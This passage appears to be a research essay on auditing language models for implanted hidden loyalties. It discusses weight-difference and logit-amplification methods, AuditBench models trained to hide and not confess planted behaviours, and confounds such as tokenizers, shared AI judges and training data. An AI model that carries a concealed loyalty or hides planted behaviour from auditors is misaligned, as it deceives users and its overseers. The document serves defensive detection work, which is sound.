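W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The σ's measure the strength of each part, in decreasing order. The auditor adds only the first part to the base and questions the resulting model, hoping that the first part carries the planted behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training not to confess. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post that introduces the method, describes this explanation as unverified. In its trials, GPT-5 read 15 answers from each reduced model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones. GPT-5 may be a better guesser than Claude Haiku 4.5, so these figures aren't directly comparable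 with AuditBench's own.

The post offers one reason for the gap. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5%. Removing the training can't make a model describe a habit it couldn't describe before. The method also did badly on the model with 52 planted beliefs about AI graders. The first part alone revealed none of the beliefs, and the first two or three parts revealed three beliefs.

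The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, needs only logits. It exaggerates the difference between the suspect and a reference while the suspect writes. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, gives a formula for this kind of amplification:

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_suspect + α(ℓ_suspect − ℓ_reference)

At some point in a text about trade, the suspect might give "Europe" a logit of 7 and "Moscow" a logit of 2, while the reference gives them 7 and −1. The suspect would then be about 148 times as likely to write "Europe" as "Moscow", so an auditor reading its answers might never see "Moscow". With α = 2, "Europe" stays at 7 and "Moscow" rises to 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, making "Moscow" nearly three times as likely as "Europe". Diff Mining compares logits on existing texts, whereas here the amplified word becomes part of the text and the suspect continues from it.

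According to the paper's abstract, adversarial decoding matches the weight method's performance on AuditBench. If the post's figures for the weight method apply, adversarial decoding scores roughly 85% to 98% on document-trained models and offers little gain on the rest. It also reportedly "generalizes to settings without base model access" when the reference is "safety-prompted". The abstract includes no success rate for that case, so any loss of accuracy could be small or large.

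### What a prompted reference can cancel

A safety-prompted reference is a model instructed to behave safely. The abstract specifies neither the wording of the instruction nor which model's weights the reference uses. The reference is most likely the suspect model itself, since every auditor has it and its vocabulary is sure to match. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a method for drawing out rare misbehaviour, takes a similar shortcut in one of its comparisons by using a prompted model where the original technique called for a fine-tuned one.

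If the reference is the suspect under a safety instruction s, the auditor amplifies ℓ(v | x) − ℓ(v | s, x), the change in token v's logit when the instruction is absent. Suppose each logit is the sum of m, what the model would have computed without the implant, and h, what the implant adds. The difference is then

[m(v | x) − m(v | s, x)] + [h(v | x) − h(v | s, x)]

The tested model and the safety-prompted reference have the same weights, so if a company's name is likely only because the training data mentions it often, that effect should largely cancel when the two are compared. It wouldn't if the reference were another developer's model.

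However, the comparison can also cancel some or all of the loyalty's effect. If the loyalty adds 3 to the logit of "Moscow" normally and 1 under the safety instruction, the auditor sees a difference of 2. If it adds 3 either way, the auditor sees no difference. Comparing the model with a trusted base checkpoint would show the full 3 in both cases.

The method therefore works best on behaviour that a safety instruction suppresses, which might include encouraging political violence. It may work less well on a mild preference for Russia in a policy discussion, because a model can favour Russia without saying anything that looks unsafe. For that kind of loyalty, an auditor could instead tell the reference to treat all countries alike, but this would fail if the loyalty was strong enough to override the instruction.

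The first bracket is a separate problem because a safety instruction changes any model's answers, usually towards warnings and refusals, and amplification exaggerates those changes too. The auditor can estimate this ordinary effect by running the same comparison on public models that nobody suspects. Repeating the comparison with matched controls in place of the principal would also help, since warnings about one country should resemble warnings about another.

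### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can train a reference model instead of finding an existing one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a clean public model, possibly from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are. The reference is trained to match the suspect on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour, so the activations should differ more on those prompts and on others about similar subjects.

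The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score and checked whether the groups related to the hidden behaviour came near the top. A perfect ranking gets 1. One altered Qwen model favours redistribution of wealth, but only when the user claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position. The ranking for this model got 0.63, against about 0.31 for a random order. For political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers hadn't planted, the ranking got 0.54 with one measure of distance and 0.30 with another, against 0.16 for a random order.

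The censorship result matters because the behaviour came from the developer's own training. But the method assumes that the suspect behaves normally on the ordinary prompts. A model that slightly favoured its principal in everyday conversation would pass that bias to the reference, and the comparison would not reveal the loyalty. An innocent subject that the 10,000 prompts missed could also produce a gap, so the 518 groups need to include many unrelated subjects.

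*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of the suspect model's weights on a behaviour the auditor has in mind. This brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it, but fine-tuning too many weights makes them indistinguishable from models that don't. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B, and the paper also applies it to behaviours that nobody had planted in open models. An auditor with a list of possible principals can test each in turn, but still needs a model without the loyalty to show what a normal response looks like.

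### From altered models to models built from scratch

Every planted behaviour in these tests was added by fine-tuning a known open model, which probably makes some of the methods look better than they are. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues observe in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) that narrowly fine-tuned models memorise the planted text word for word. Minder and colleagues found that traces of fine-tuning faded when they mixed unrelated text into the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely.

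A real attacker's loyalty could also be easier to detect than the planted ones. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty less reliably with Petri than in conversations resembling their training, and the researchers think a well-resourced attacker could close this gap. A loyalty that appeared more reliably would do more harm, but it would also give auditors more chances to observe it.

Several of the strongest methods also depend on a known ancestor. The weight method has to subtract the ancestor's weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a base model on different behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all the copies report what they learned. They describe their results on an existing auditing benchmark as state-of-the-art. For a closed model built from scratch, outsiders have no base model to copy.

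None of these experiments tests a loyalty present from pretraining. AuditBench's document-trained models learned their behaviour from documents, which also make up most pretraining data, but the proportions are very different. Each model was trained on 40,000 documents on one theme. If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, they would make up less than one part in 100,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data. These tests don't show whether a loyalty learned from such a small share would be as easy to draw out, or whether it would survive post-training.

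A model with a loyalty from pretraining also has no unaltered version, so an auditor can't get a baseline score like the one that made Lamerton and Roger's 40% interpretable. Researchers could create a baseline by training two small models from scratch with the same recipe, except that one is given a harmless planted preference. Several pairs would be better, because different random starting weights are enough to make models differ.

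## How data, architecture and tokenizer create differences without an implant

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can compare the result with the original, so they know that any difference came from their own training. Auditors can't assume this with most fallback references, because the audited model and the reference may differ in their training text, their architecture and how they split the same name into tokens. Any of these can produce a gap that looks like a loyalty. Auditors can correct for some of them, but no single correction works for all.

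### Region and language

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compared 19 models from America, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, without hinting that they were interested in its attitude. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how positive the description was on a five-point scale. They did this in up to six languages, depending on which the model supported.

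Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. But this comparison changes both region and language, so it can't show how much each contributed. The study's regional averages have a milder form of the same problem, because they pool every model-language pairing and the mix of languages differs by region. Going by the languages each model supports, 4 of the 12 pairings for Chinese models are in Chinese, compared with 4 of the 30 for American models.

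An auditor can remove differences caused by prompt language by asking both models the same questions in the same language. When Buyl and colleagues compared models from the same country this way, the models still differed. In English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty.

Even in a single language, differences between models from different regions could come from the text their developers collected, the customers they want to serve or the local rules they have to follow. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little. In their study, each model also graded its own descriptions, so a model that grades leniently will seem to admire everyone. An auditor can avoid this by using one judge for all the descriptions.

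Some regional differences come from policies that developers or governments have announced. Teuken, a German model whose makers set out to reflect European values, was a clear outlier when it answered in French and Spanish. Chinese content rules are also public, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* separates restrictions that a government requires from biases that a model picks up from its data. An auditor can read the policy and test whether the model's favouritism goes beyond it. For example, a rule about national unity could explain why a model won't discuss Taiwan, but not why it praises one Chinese carmaker over another.

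Differences between countries' models also depend on the subject. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire on Swiss policy, with questions such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage. All 66 fell in a narrow range to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre, and the developer's country didn't predict where in that range a model would fall (p = 0.87). This hardly contradicts Buyl and colleagues, since a Chinese developer has little reason to care about Swiss wage policy. But it means auditors can't measure the normal gap between two countries' models on one subject and apply it to another.

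### Where a national preference enters

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether training text alone can produce such a preference. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched media that the Chinese state coordinates. The share reached 24% among Chinese documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on such media. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

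The 6,400 documents came after the rest of the pretraining, so they may have had more influence than the same number scattered among trillions of tokens. But Meta's original model and the altered one had the same architecture and tokenizer, so the added text caused the difference between them.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, place the origin later, in post-training. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open models on disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably, so that a model with a real preference would have to switch its answer. They also swapped the order of the countries.

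Preference scores are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country. With so few families, that count could be luck (p = 0.125), although a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

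The two findings are compatible. Text can create a preference, as it did in Llama, and a developer's post-training can also create or strengthen one. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out that a base model has a preference that multiple-choice questions fail to bring out. They also can't tell whether a developer intended a national preference or produced it by accident while training the model to be helpful and harmless. An auditor who had Qwen's base checkpoint would therefore know when the preference appeared but not why.

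They also repeated the test with invented countries. Qwen most favoured "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and least favoured "Bretherland", which sounds English. Nobody can have trained Qwen to support Zhaodong, so its preference must have spread from real countries to invented ones with similar-sounding names. Auditors could use invented companies and executives in the same way. If a model favours a made-up Chinese phone company as much as it favours Huawei, it probably has a general national preference rather than a loyalty to Huawei.

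### How often a name appears, and when

Outsiders can't count how often a name occurs in most models' training data, but OLMo's data is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of that data. They then showed OLMo models pairs of names, asked which was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between this ranking and the number of mentions averaged 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement.

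A name's frequency therefore affects a model's estimate of its owner's prominence, but prominence is different from approval. Thousands of articles about a company's frauds would make it prominent without making it admired. An auditor also has to consider the tone of the text, which is consistently favourable in state media.

Models also differ in how strongly fame affects their choices. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured this bias in multiple-choice answers as a correlation, where −1 is the strongest possible bias. The correlation ranged from −0.76 for the Phi family to −0.95 for Falcon, and the study tentatively attributes this spread to pretraining data. If a suspect model prefers a famous company more strongly than the reference model does, it may prefer every famous company more strongly.

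Matched controls reduce this problem only if they match the principal in fame as well as in kind. Wikipedia pageviews are a convenient proxy for fame. In the OLMo study, their correlation with mentions in the training data averaged 0.755, but only 0.10 among the 200 least-mentioned names of each type. Pageviews could help an auditor find a control for a head of state, but would be nearly useless for an obscure official or a small contractor. For those, the auditor would do better to count mentions in an open dataset, though the closed one may not resemble it.

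Training data also ends at a certain date. Mozafari and colleagues ignored pageviews from after 2024, when OLMo's data ends, because interest in some subjects, such as Greenland, may have grown since. Different cut-off dates alone could make two models disagree about Greenland. An auditor can limit questions to events before both dates, or give both models the same documents and ask them to rely on those. The second approach works better for facts than for attitudes, which a few documents in the prompt may not change.

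### References that learned from the same sources

Models can differ for innocent reasons. Models from separate companies can also share a bias, and comparing them would not reveal it. Auditors who use another developer's model for comparison assume that one principal is unlikely to have influenced both models, but both may have learned from the same web pages or the same third model.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that models usually answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick a favourite. Across 102 models, the most common answer changed in this way for 26 of 42 kinds of product, and the shift appeared in models from every major developer. A model showing this shift would therefore look normal when compared with another developer's model.

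Parikh traced the shift in three sets of open models with a checkpoint for each stage of training. Most of it came from direct preference optimisation, the stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the models had to choose from a fixed list, this stage raised the share of the new favourites over the old ones by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet brands hardly appear in the pairs. In 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, Parikh found the new favourite in only three of the better answers.

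The likely source is the model that judges which answers are better. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this for Tulu 3, one of the three sets of models, and the training moved Tulu 3's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o itself favours (90% interval 2 to 14). This evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that had rated Tulu 3's data, and the other two sets of models had no single judge to test against.

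If a judge like this had a loyalty, that loyalty could spread to the models of several developers, none of whom intended it. Comparing those models with one another would reveal nothing wrong, and a model trained without the judge might stand out instead. Distillation has a similar effect when several developers train on the same teacher's answers, and comparing the models' weights won't reveal it.

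Shared web data also makes a reference model less reliable. Waight and colleagues took distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media and found that commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of them, so the models had probably trained on that media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining data. A Western model is therefore an imperfect reference for loyalty to the Chinese state. If it trained on some of the same favourable text as Qwen, comparing the two will understate Qwen's preference for that state.

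Adding more references helps less than it seems to. If n references have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, five references provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred provide less than 1.7 would. Nobody has measured ρ for loyalties, but it may be high for political questions. On the Swiss questionnaire, leading models from different families agreed with each other 92.3% of the time by Barmettler's measure, while politicians within a single party agreed 88.6% of the time. A few references with different data, teachers and judges are more useful than many popular models. Developers seldom disclose all three, so an auditor may have to include an older, less capable model from before AI judges became common.

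### Why activations don't line up

Comparing activations brings in differences that have nothing to do with what the models learned. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. If Q is any rotation and Qᵀ its reverse, then

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

If Q is a rotation, a model with activations Qx and weights WQᵀ computes exactly the same output as one with activations x and weights W. One model might represent a company by the direction (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1). Subtracting the second direction from the first gives (1, −1), which looks like a large difference even though both models treat the company identically. Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, but when they are trained from different random weights, nothing aligns their directions.

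A linear map, like the one that carried some features between Llama and Qwen in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, can correct for part of this. If x is an activation in the reference and y the activation for the same text in the suspect, the auditor chooses W and b to minimise

Σ ‖y − (Wx + b)‖²

But the fitted map can include a loyalty and so hide it. The best b makes the errors average to zero, so b absorbs any shift present in all of the suspect's activations. If the suspect always represents a certain company as trustworthy and the company appears often in the fitting text, W can absorb that association too. An auditor could leave the company out of the fitting text and then measure the map's error in predicting the suspect's activations when the company is mentioned. Doing the same for each matched control would show how large the error normally is for a name left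 out of the fitting text.

### Size and chance

Larger models reflect their data more closely in some respects. When researchers asked OLMo to score each name's popularity directly, the average correlation with the number of mentions was 0.614 at 7 billion parameters and 0.753 at 32 billion. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models were more favourable towards China's government in Chinese, and that this difference also grew with model size. An auditor who compares a large suspect model with a small reference model could therefore find a gap even if both had learned from the same text. If a developer publishes several sizes of a model, the auditor can compare those first to see how much size alone contributes.

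Two models can also differ by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same code and English text, and differed only in the random seed, which also determined how the text was shuffled into batches.

They measured how often runs gave the same multiple-choice answers, using Cohen's kappa:

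κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, two runs gave the same answer about 62.5% of the time. These models were small and often wrong, and two strong models would agree more often because both knew the answer. But questions about whether a company deserves praise have no correct answer for models to converge on.

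Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. This distinction doesn't help an auditor much, because an unreliable loyalty test would produce gaps in the same way. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in error during training. An auditor who used one of them as the reference could mistake its peculiarities for those of the suspect model.

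Retraining with new seeds shows how large a gap chance can produce, but it takes many runs. Even if the suspect is more extreme than all ten models retrained from the same recipe, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Retraining a frontier model even once is too expensive for an outside auditor, who would have to retrain small models and assume that large ones vary no more.

### Whether models converge

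In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that good models end up representing the world in much the same way. If they are right, architecture, data and chance should create only small differences between capable models, and an auditor could treat the remaining differences with more suspicion.

Tests of the idea have given conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways similarity scores mislead. Wide models, which have many activations per token, can score well even if they are unrelated. Deep models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match scores higher by chance. After correcting for both, the study found little evidence that models share an overall layout, but there was still local agreement about which items are near neighbours.

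You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes both the scale and the kind of agreement at once. When they tested each separately in vision-language models, agreement about which items are related held up both locally and across the whole layout, but agreement about exact distances was much weaker. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of the first result for open language models, with strong global alignment and weaker local alignment, but with the caveat that the answer depends on the measure and the texts used.

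Similarity between models can also come from shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The study concludes that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and that training makes models less similar. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, by one measure, architecture type predicts similarity better than developer or data origin does, though a second measure was inconclusive. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

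The modest claim is enough to make comparisons between developers possible, but not to make every difference suspicious. The best-supported agreement concerns which things are related, so auditors would do better to compare a name's neighbours than its exact distances from other concepts. One common measure is

overlap = (neighbours that both models list) / k

where each model lists its k nearest items. If a company's ten nearest neighbours include seven in common, the overlap is 0.7. The auditor would need the same figure for many similar companies before calling 0.7 low. None of these studies tested whether a loyalty changes a name's neighbours, and a loyalty to one person could easily leave the overall similarity between two models untouched.

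### One name, different tokens

Tokenizers complicate any comparison of probabilities. Developers commonly build a vocabulary with a program that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a sample of text, so names that are common in the sample become single tokens, while rare names stay split into several.

Suppose "Huawei" is a single token in model A, which gives it a probability of 1% at some point in a text. Model B splits the name into "Hua" and "wei", and gives "Hua" a probability of 5% at that point and "wei" 20% after "Hua". The full name has the same probability in both models, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. An auditor who compared only the first tokens would think B five times as likely to mention Huawei. One who took the usual average of B's two log-probabilities and converted it back to a probability would get 10%, ten times A's figure.

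The remedy is to add the log-probabilities of all the pieces instead of averaging them. Parikh scored brand names this way. Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining method can't do this directly because it ranks single tokens. The crosscoder study avoided the problem by aligning stretches of text.

Whole sentences need a similar correction. The sentence "Huawei makes good phones" is 24 bytes long. Suppose each of two models gives it a total probability of about one in 17 million, which is 2⁻²⁴, or 24 bits. Model A reads it as 4 tokens and model B as 8. Perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text, is

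perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens)

For A this is 2^(24/4) = 64, and for B it is 2^(24/8) = 8. Model B seems far less surprised by praise for Huawei, although both models find the sentence exactly as likely. Dividing by the length of the text instead removes the discrepancy:

bits per byte = total bits / number of bytes = 24/24 = 1

Both models score 1 bit per byte, as they should.

Even after this correction, the score slightly overstates the bits, because it normally counts only the standard token sequence and a model could produce the same sentence through others. Bytes also measure length differently in different scripts. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, "China" takes five bytes for five letters, while its Chinese name takes six bytes for two characters. Auditors can therefore use bits per byte to compare two models on the same text, but not to compare a model's attitude in English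 with its attitude in Chinese.

Averaging over a long text can also hide a difference. If one model assigns a name eight times the probability that another does, a difference of 3 bits, the score of a 1,000-byte article changes by only 0.003 bits per byte. The auditor should therefore report the bits for the name separately.

The correction also doesn't show why a score is low. If "Huawei makes good phones" appeared on many pages that only one developer collected, that developer's model would assign it a higher probability. To reduce this effect, the auditor can put the name in the prompt and score only what follows. The auditor would measure the bits for " good phones" in each model after "Huawei makes" and after "Xiaomi makes". The scored text is then identical for both companies and excludes their names, but real differences in what people write about their phones still affect the score.

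Tokenizers can also affect what a model learns. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state-coordinated media, its answers changed in other languages too, mostly in those with similar writing systems and therefore overlapping tokens. With a different tokenizer, the same bias might have spread to different languages, and adjusting the scores cannot remove that difference.

Multiple-choice questions avoid scoring names, since the auditor reads only the probabilities of "A" and "B". But models format their answers differently. The chat version of GLM 4 put almost all its probability on a new line, leaving about three parts in 100 million for the letters. The chat version of Yi 1.5 often began with a bracket. Yi's score at the first token rose from −0.47 to −0.22 after post-training, so it seemed to have become friendlier to China. When Bladon and Bent supplied the opening bracket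 and read the next token, the score was −0.72, so post-training had moved it the other way. Counting variants such as "A" with a space before it hardly changed Yi's result. They also checked their scores by letting all seven models explain their reasoning before choosing, and the preferences kept the same sign in six of the seven.

Auditors of closed models usually see only finished answers, so they avoid most of these problems. But if they limit answer length, they should set the limit in words or characters rather than tokens. A limit of 100 tokens allows more text from a model with longer tokens, and a judge might rate the fuller answer as more favourable.

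### What each reference controls for

The most useful single precaution is to compare two gaps instead of two scores. Let s(S, P) be the suspect's score for the principal, C a matched control and R the reference model. The auditor computes

D = [s(S, P) − s(S, C)] − [s(R, P) − s(R, C)]

Suppose the suspect gives the principal 4.2 out of 5 and the control 3.6, while the reference gives them 3.5 and 3.3. Then D = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The suspect's general tendency to score high cancels because it raises both of its scores. The principal's real merits cancel if both models' scores reflect them.

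Testing proposals from both progressives and conservatives helps auditors avoid mistaking a general voting habit for a political preference. When Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. An auditor who had tested only one party's proposals would have seen what looked like hostility to that party.

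D still includes anything specific to one model and one name. This covers an implanted loyalty, but also the effect of flattering articles that only the suspect's developer collected, so D can be large without an implant. If the reference shares the loyalty, D will be too small. The table shows which of these errors is more likely for each choice of reference.

| Fallback reference | Training data | Open policies and ordinary post-training | Architecture and size | Random seed | Tokenizer | Loyalty it would miss |
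|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ancestor | Controlled up to the point where the suspect's training diverged | Not controlled | Usually controlled, unless the developer reshaped the model | Starting weights controlled | Usually controlled | One already in the ancestor |
| Developer's earlier release | Often controlled within a generation, seldom across generations | Partly controlled | Often controlled within a generation | Controlled only if both releases grew from the same pretrained model | Often controlled | One present in both releases |
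| One model from another developer | Not controlled, apart from shared web text | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Seldom controlled | One spread by a shared teacher, judge or web source |
| Several other developers' models | Quirks of single models average out; shared ones remain | Quirks of single developers average out | Partly averaged out | Partly averaged out | Needs scores for whole strings | One that most of the references share |
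| Same model, different instructions | Controlled | Controlled only if the instruction doesn't trigger them | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled | One that the instruction doesn't change |
| Same model, matched control | Controlled only if both names are equally prominent and people write about them in a similar tone | General policies controlled; policies about the principal not | Controlled | General quirks controlled; quirks about one name not | Controlled if the auditor doesn't score the names themselves | One that favours the control as well |

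## From a divergence to a finding of deliberate implant

An auditor who reports an implanted loyalty makes three claims: the suspect model differs from its references (divergence), the difference favours a particular principal (favouritism), and someone intended that effect (intent). To show divergence, the auditor needs enough answers from each model to rule out chance. To show favouritism, the auditor also needs matched controls and some account of what the principal would want. Evidence of intent mostly has to come from outside the model.

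A model can show favouritism without any sign that anyone intended it. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested models for the evaluation company Vals AI and found that some inserted Chinese government terminology into routine work, implying that Taiwan is part of China. One was OpenAI's newest image model, although OpenAI has no obvious reason to want wording that suits Beijing. Someone can also plant a loyalty that later training erases, leaving a model that shows no favouritism.

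### Measuring favouritism

An auditor with several controls and several references can still calculate D, the measure from the previous section, by averaging over each group:

D = (suspect's score for the entity − its average score for the matched controls) − (the same gap, averaged over the references)

Suppose the score is the share of answers that a judge rates as favourable. The suspect scores 0.70 for the principal and 0.50 for the controls, and the references score 0.60 and 0.50. Then

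D = (0.70 − 0.50) − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.10

To attribute this 0.10 to an implant, the auditor has to assume that without one the suspect's gap would have equalled the references' gap. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they use the same subtraction to estimate the effect of a policy. The auditor can't test this assumption directly, because that would require observing the suspect without any implant, but can check it indirectly by calculating D for names that nobody suspects. If D for twenty ordinary companies ranges from −0.12 to 0.12, a value of 0.10 is unremarkable.

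The assumption also depends on the scale. Suppose a second suspect, compared with the same references, scores 0.97 for the principal and 0.90 for the controls. Its gap is 0.07, so D is −0.03 and the model looks slightly hostile to the principal. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), its gap is 1.28 and the references' gap is 0.41, so D is +0.87 and the model looks partial. An auditor who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore choose the verdict. NIST argues in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing the results, and the choice of scale is part of such a model.

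Small samples make D unreliable as well. If each of the four scores in the first example comes from N independent answers, the standard error of D is √(0.95/N). With 100 answers per score, it is about 0.10, as large as D itself. For an 80% chance of detecting a true D of 0.10 at the 5% level, the auditor needs about 750 answers per score. More answers reduce this error, but the auditor needs more models to estimate how much innocent models differ from one another.

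### How many references it takes

Suppose the auditor calculates the gap between the principal and the controls for the suspect and for n references. Call the models exchangeable if, supposing all of them are innocent, nothing known beforehand makes any one of them more likely than another to show the largest gap. An innocent suspect then ranks first with probability

p = 1 / (n + 1)

With five references, p is 0.17 however large the suspect's gap is. It takes nineteen to reach 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

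Those figures apply to one principal, named in advance. An auditor without a particular principal in mind must test many names, each of which could raise a false alarm. With nineteen references and 1,000 names, an innocent model would rank first for about 50 of them. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 names the threshold becomes one in 20,000, so the auditor would need 19,999 references. Even a shortlist of 25 principals would require 499, and far fewer capable models from separate developers exist.

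Repeating the test on new prompts can show that a gap wasn't a fluke of the first prompts, but it is only weak evidence that someone planted the gap, because an accidental quirk about a name can be just as stable as a planted loyalty.

Control names are much easier to find than reference models. The auditor can calculate D for the principal and for m controls, and if the principal ranks first, p = 1/(m + 1), so 99 controls give p = 0.01. This test requires the names to be exchangeable instead of the models, which means that there is no innocent reason for the suspect model to treat the principal better than the controls. That is believable for one mid-sized carmaker among many, but not for the president of China.

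Auditors also increase the number of tests they run when they vary the method. Ozerov asked questions in five languages and under six conditions, five that described where the model was deployed and one that gave no description, for a total of 30 combinations. Ozerov reports how the results vary, but an auditor who published only the most striking result would be hiding the other 29.

The remedy is to fix the tests beforehand. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this when it measured the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it performed like one released eight months earlier on the suite CAISI had committed to in advance. A loyalty audit leaves at least as much room for selection, because the auditor chooses the questions,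 the controls and the judge.

### Why real models are not exchangeable

Models from one developer tend to share data and training methods, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of models from separate developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which used four American models, three of them from OpenAI. If an auditor treated those four as exchangeable references, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.20. Counting the two companies instead would raise it to 0.33.

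The suspect model may also have been trained on outputs from its reference models. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A model trained on Claude's answers may resemble Claude more than an unrelated model would, which could make a real loyalty look smaller. Training on the same web pages or with the same AI judges has similar effects.

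Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models. A suspect Chinese model could therefore look fairly ordinary beside American reference models when tested in English but extreme when tested in Chinese. Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and led them to reason about which answer they were expected to give.

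The condition fails if auditors test a model because users have already seen it praise someone, since such a model is more likely to rank first than one picked at random. Ownership can also break the condition. Grok has an innocent reason to rank first for Musk, because his company built it and none of the references. If xAI is right that Grok looked up its owner's views because it had none of its own, it would have stood out without any implant.

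An auditor can reduce some of these problems by comparing equivalent cases, such as how each model treats its own maker's chief executive. The rank still isn't a true p-value, so it is better to report it as a description, such as "first of 20 models", and to state which innocent explanations the comparison doesn't rule out.

### What a flag is worth

Even a valid p-value gives only the chance that an innocent model would look this suspicious. The probability that a flagged model has an implanted loyalty also depends on how common implants are and how often the audit detects them. Nobody knows either figure, so **the numbers in this example are invented**. Suppose 1% of models have an implant, the audit flags 80% of those, and it also flags a share f of innocent models. Then

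P(implant | flag) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + f × 0.99)

The answer is 3.9% if f is 20% and 29% if f is 2%. Better references and controls can lower f, which in this example helps the auditor more than better detection could. Raising detection from 80% to 100% with f at 20% would increase the answer only to 4.8%.

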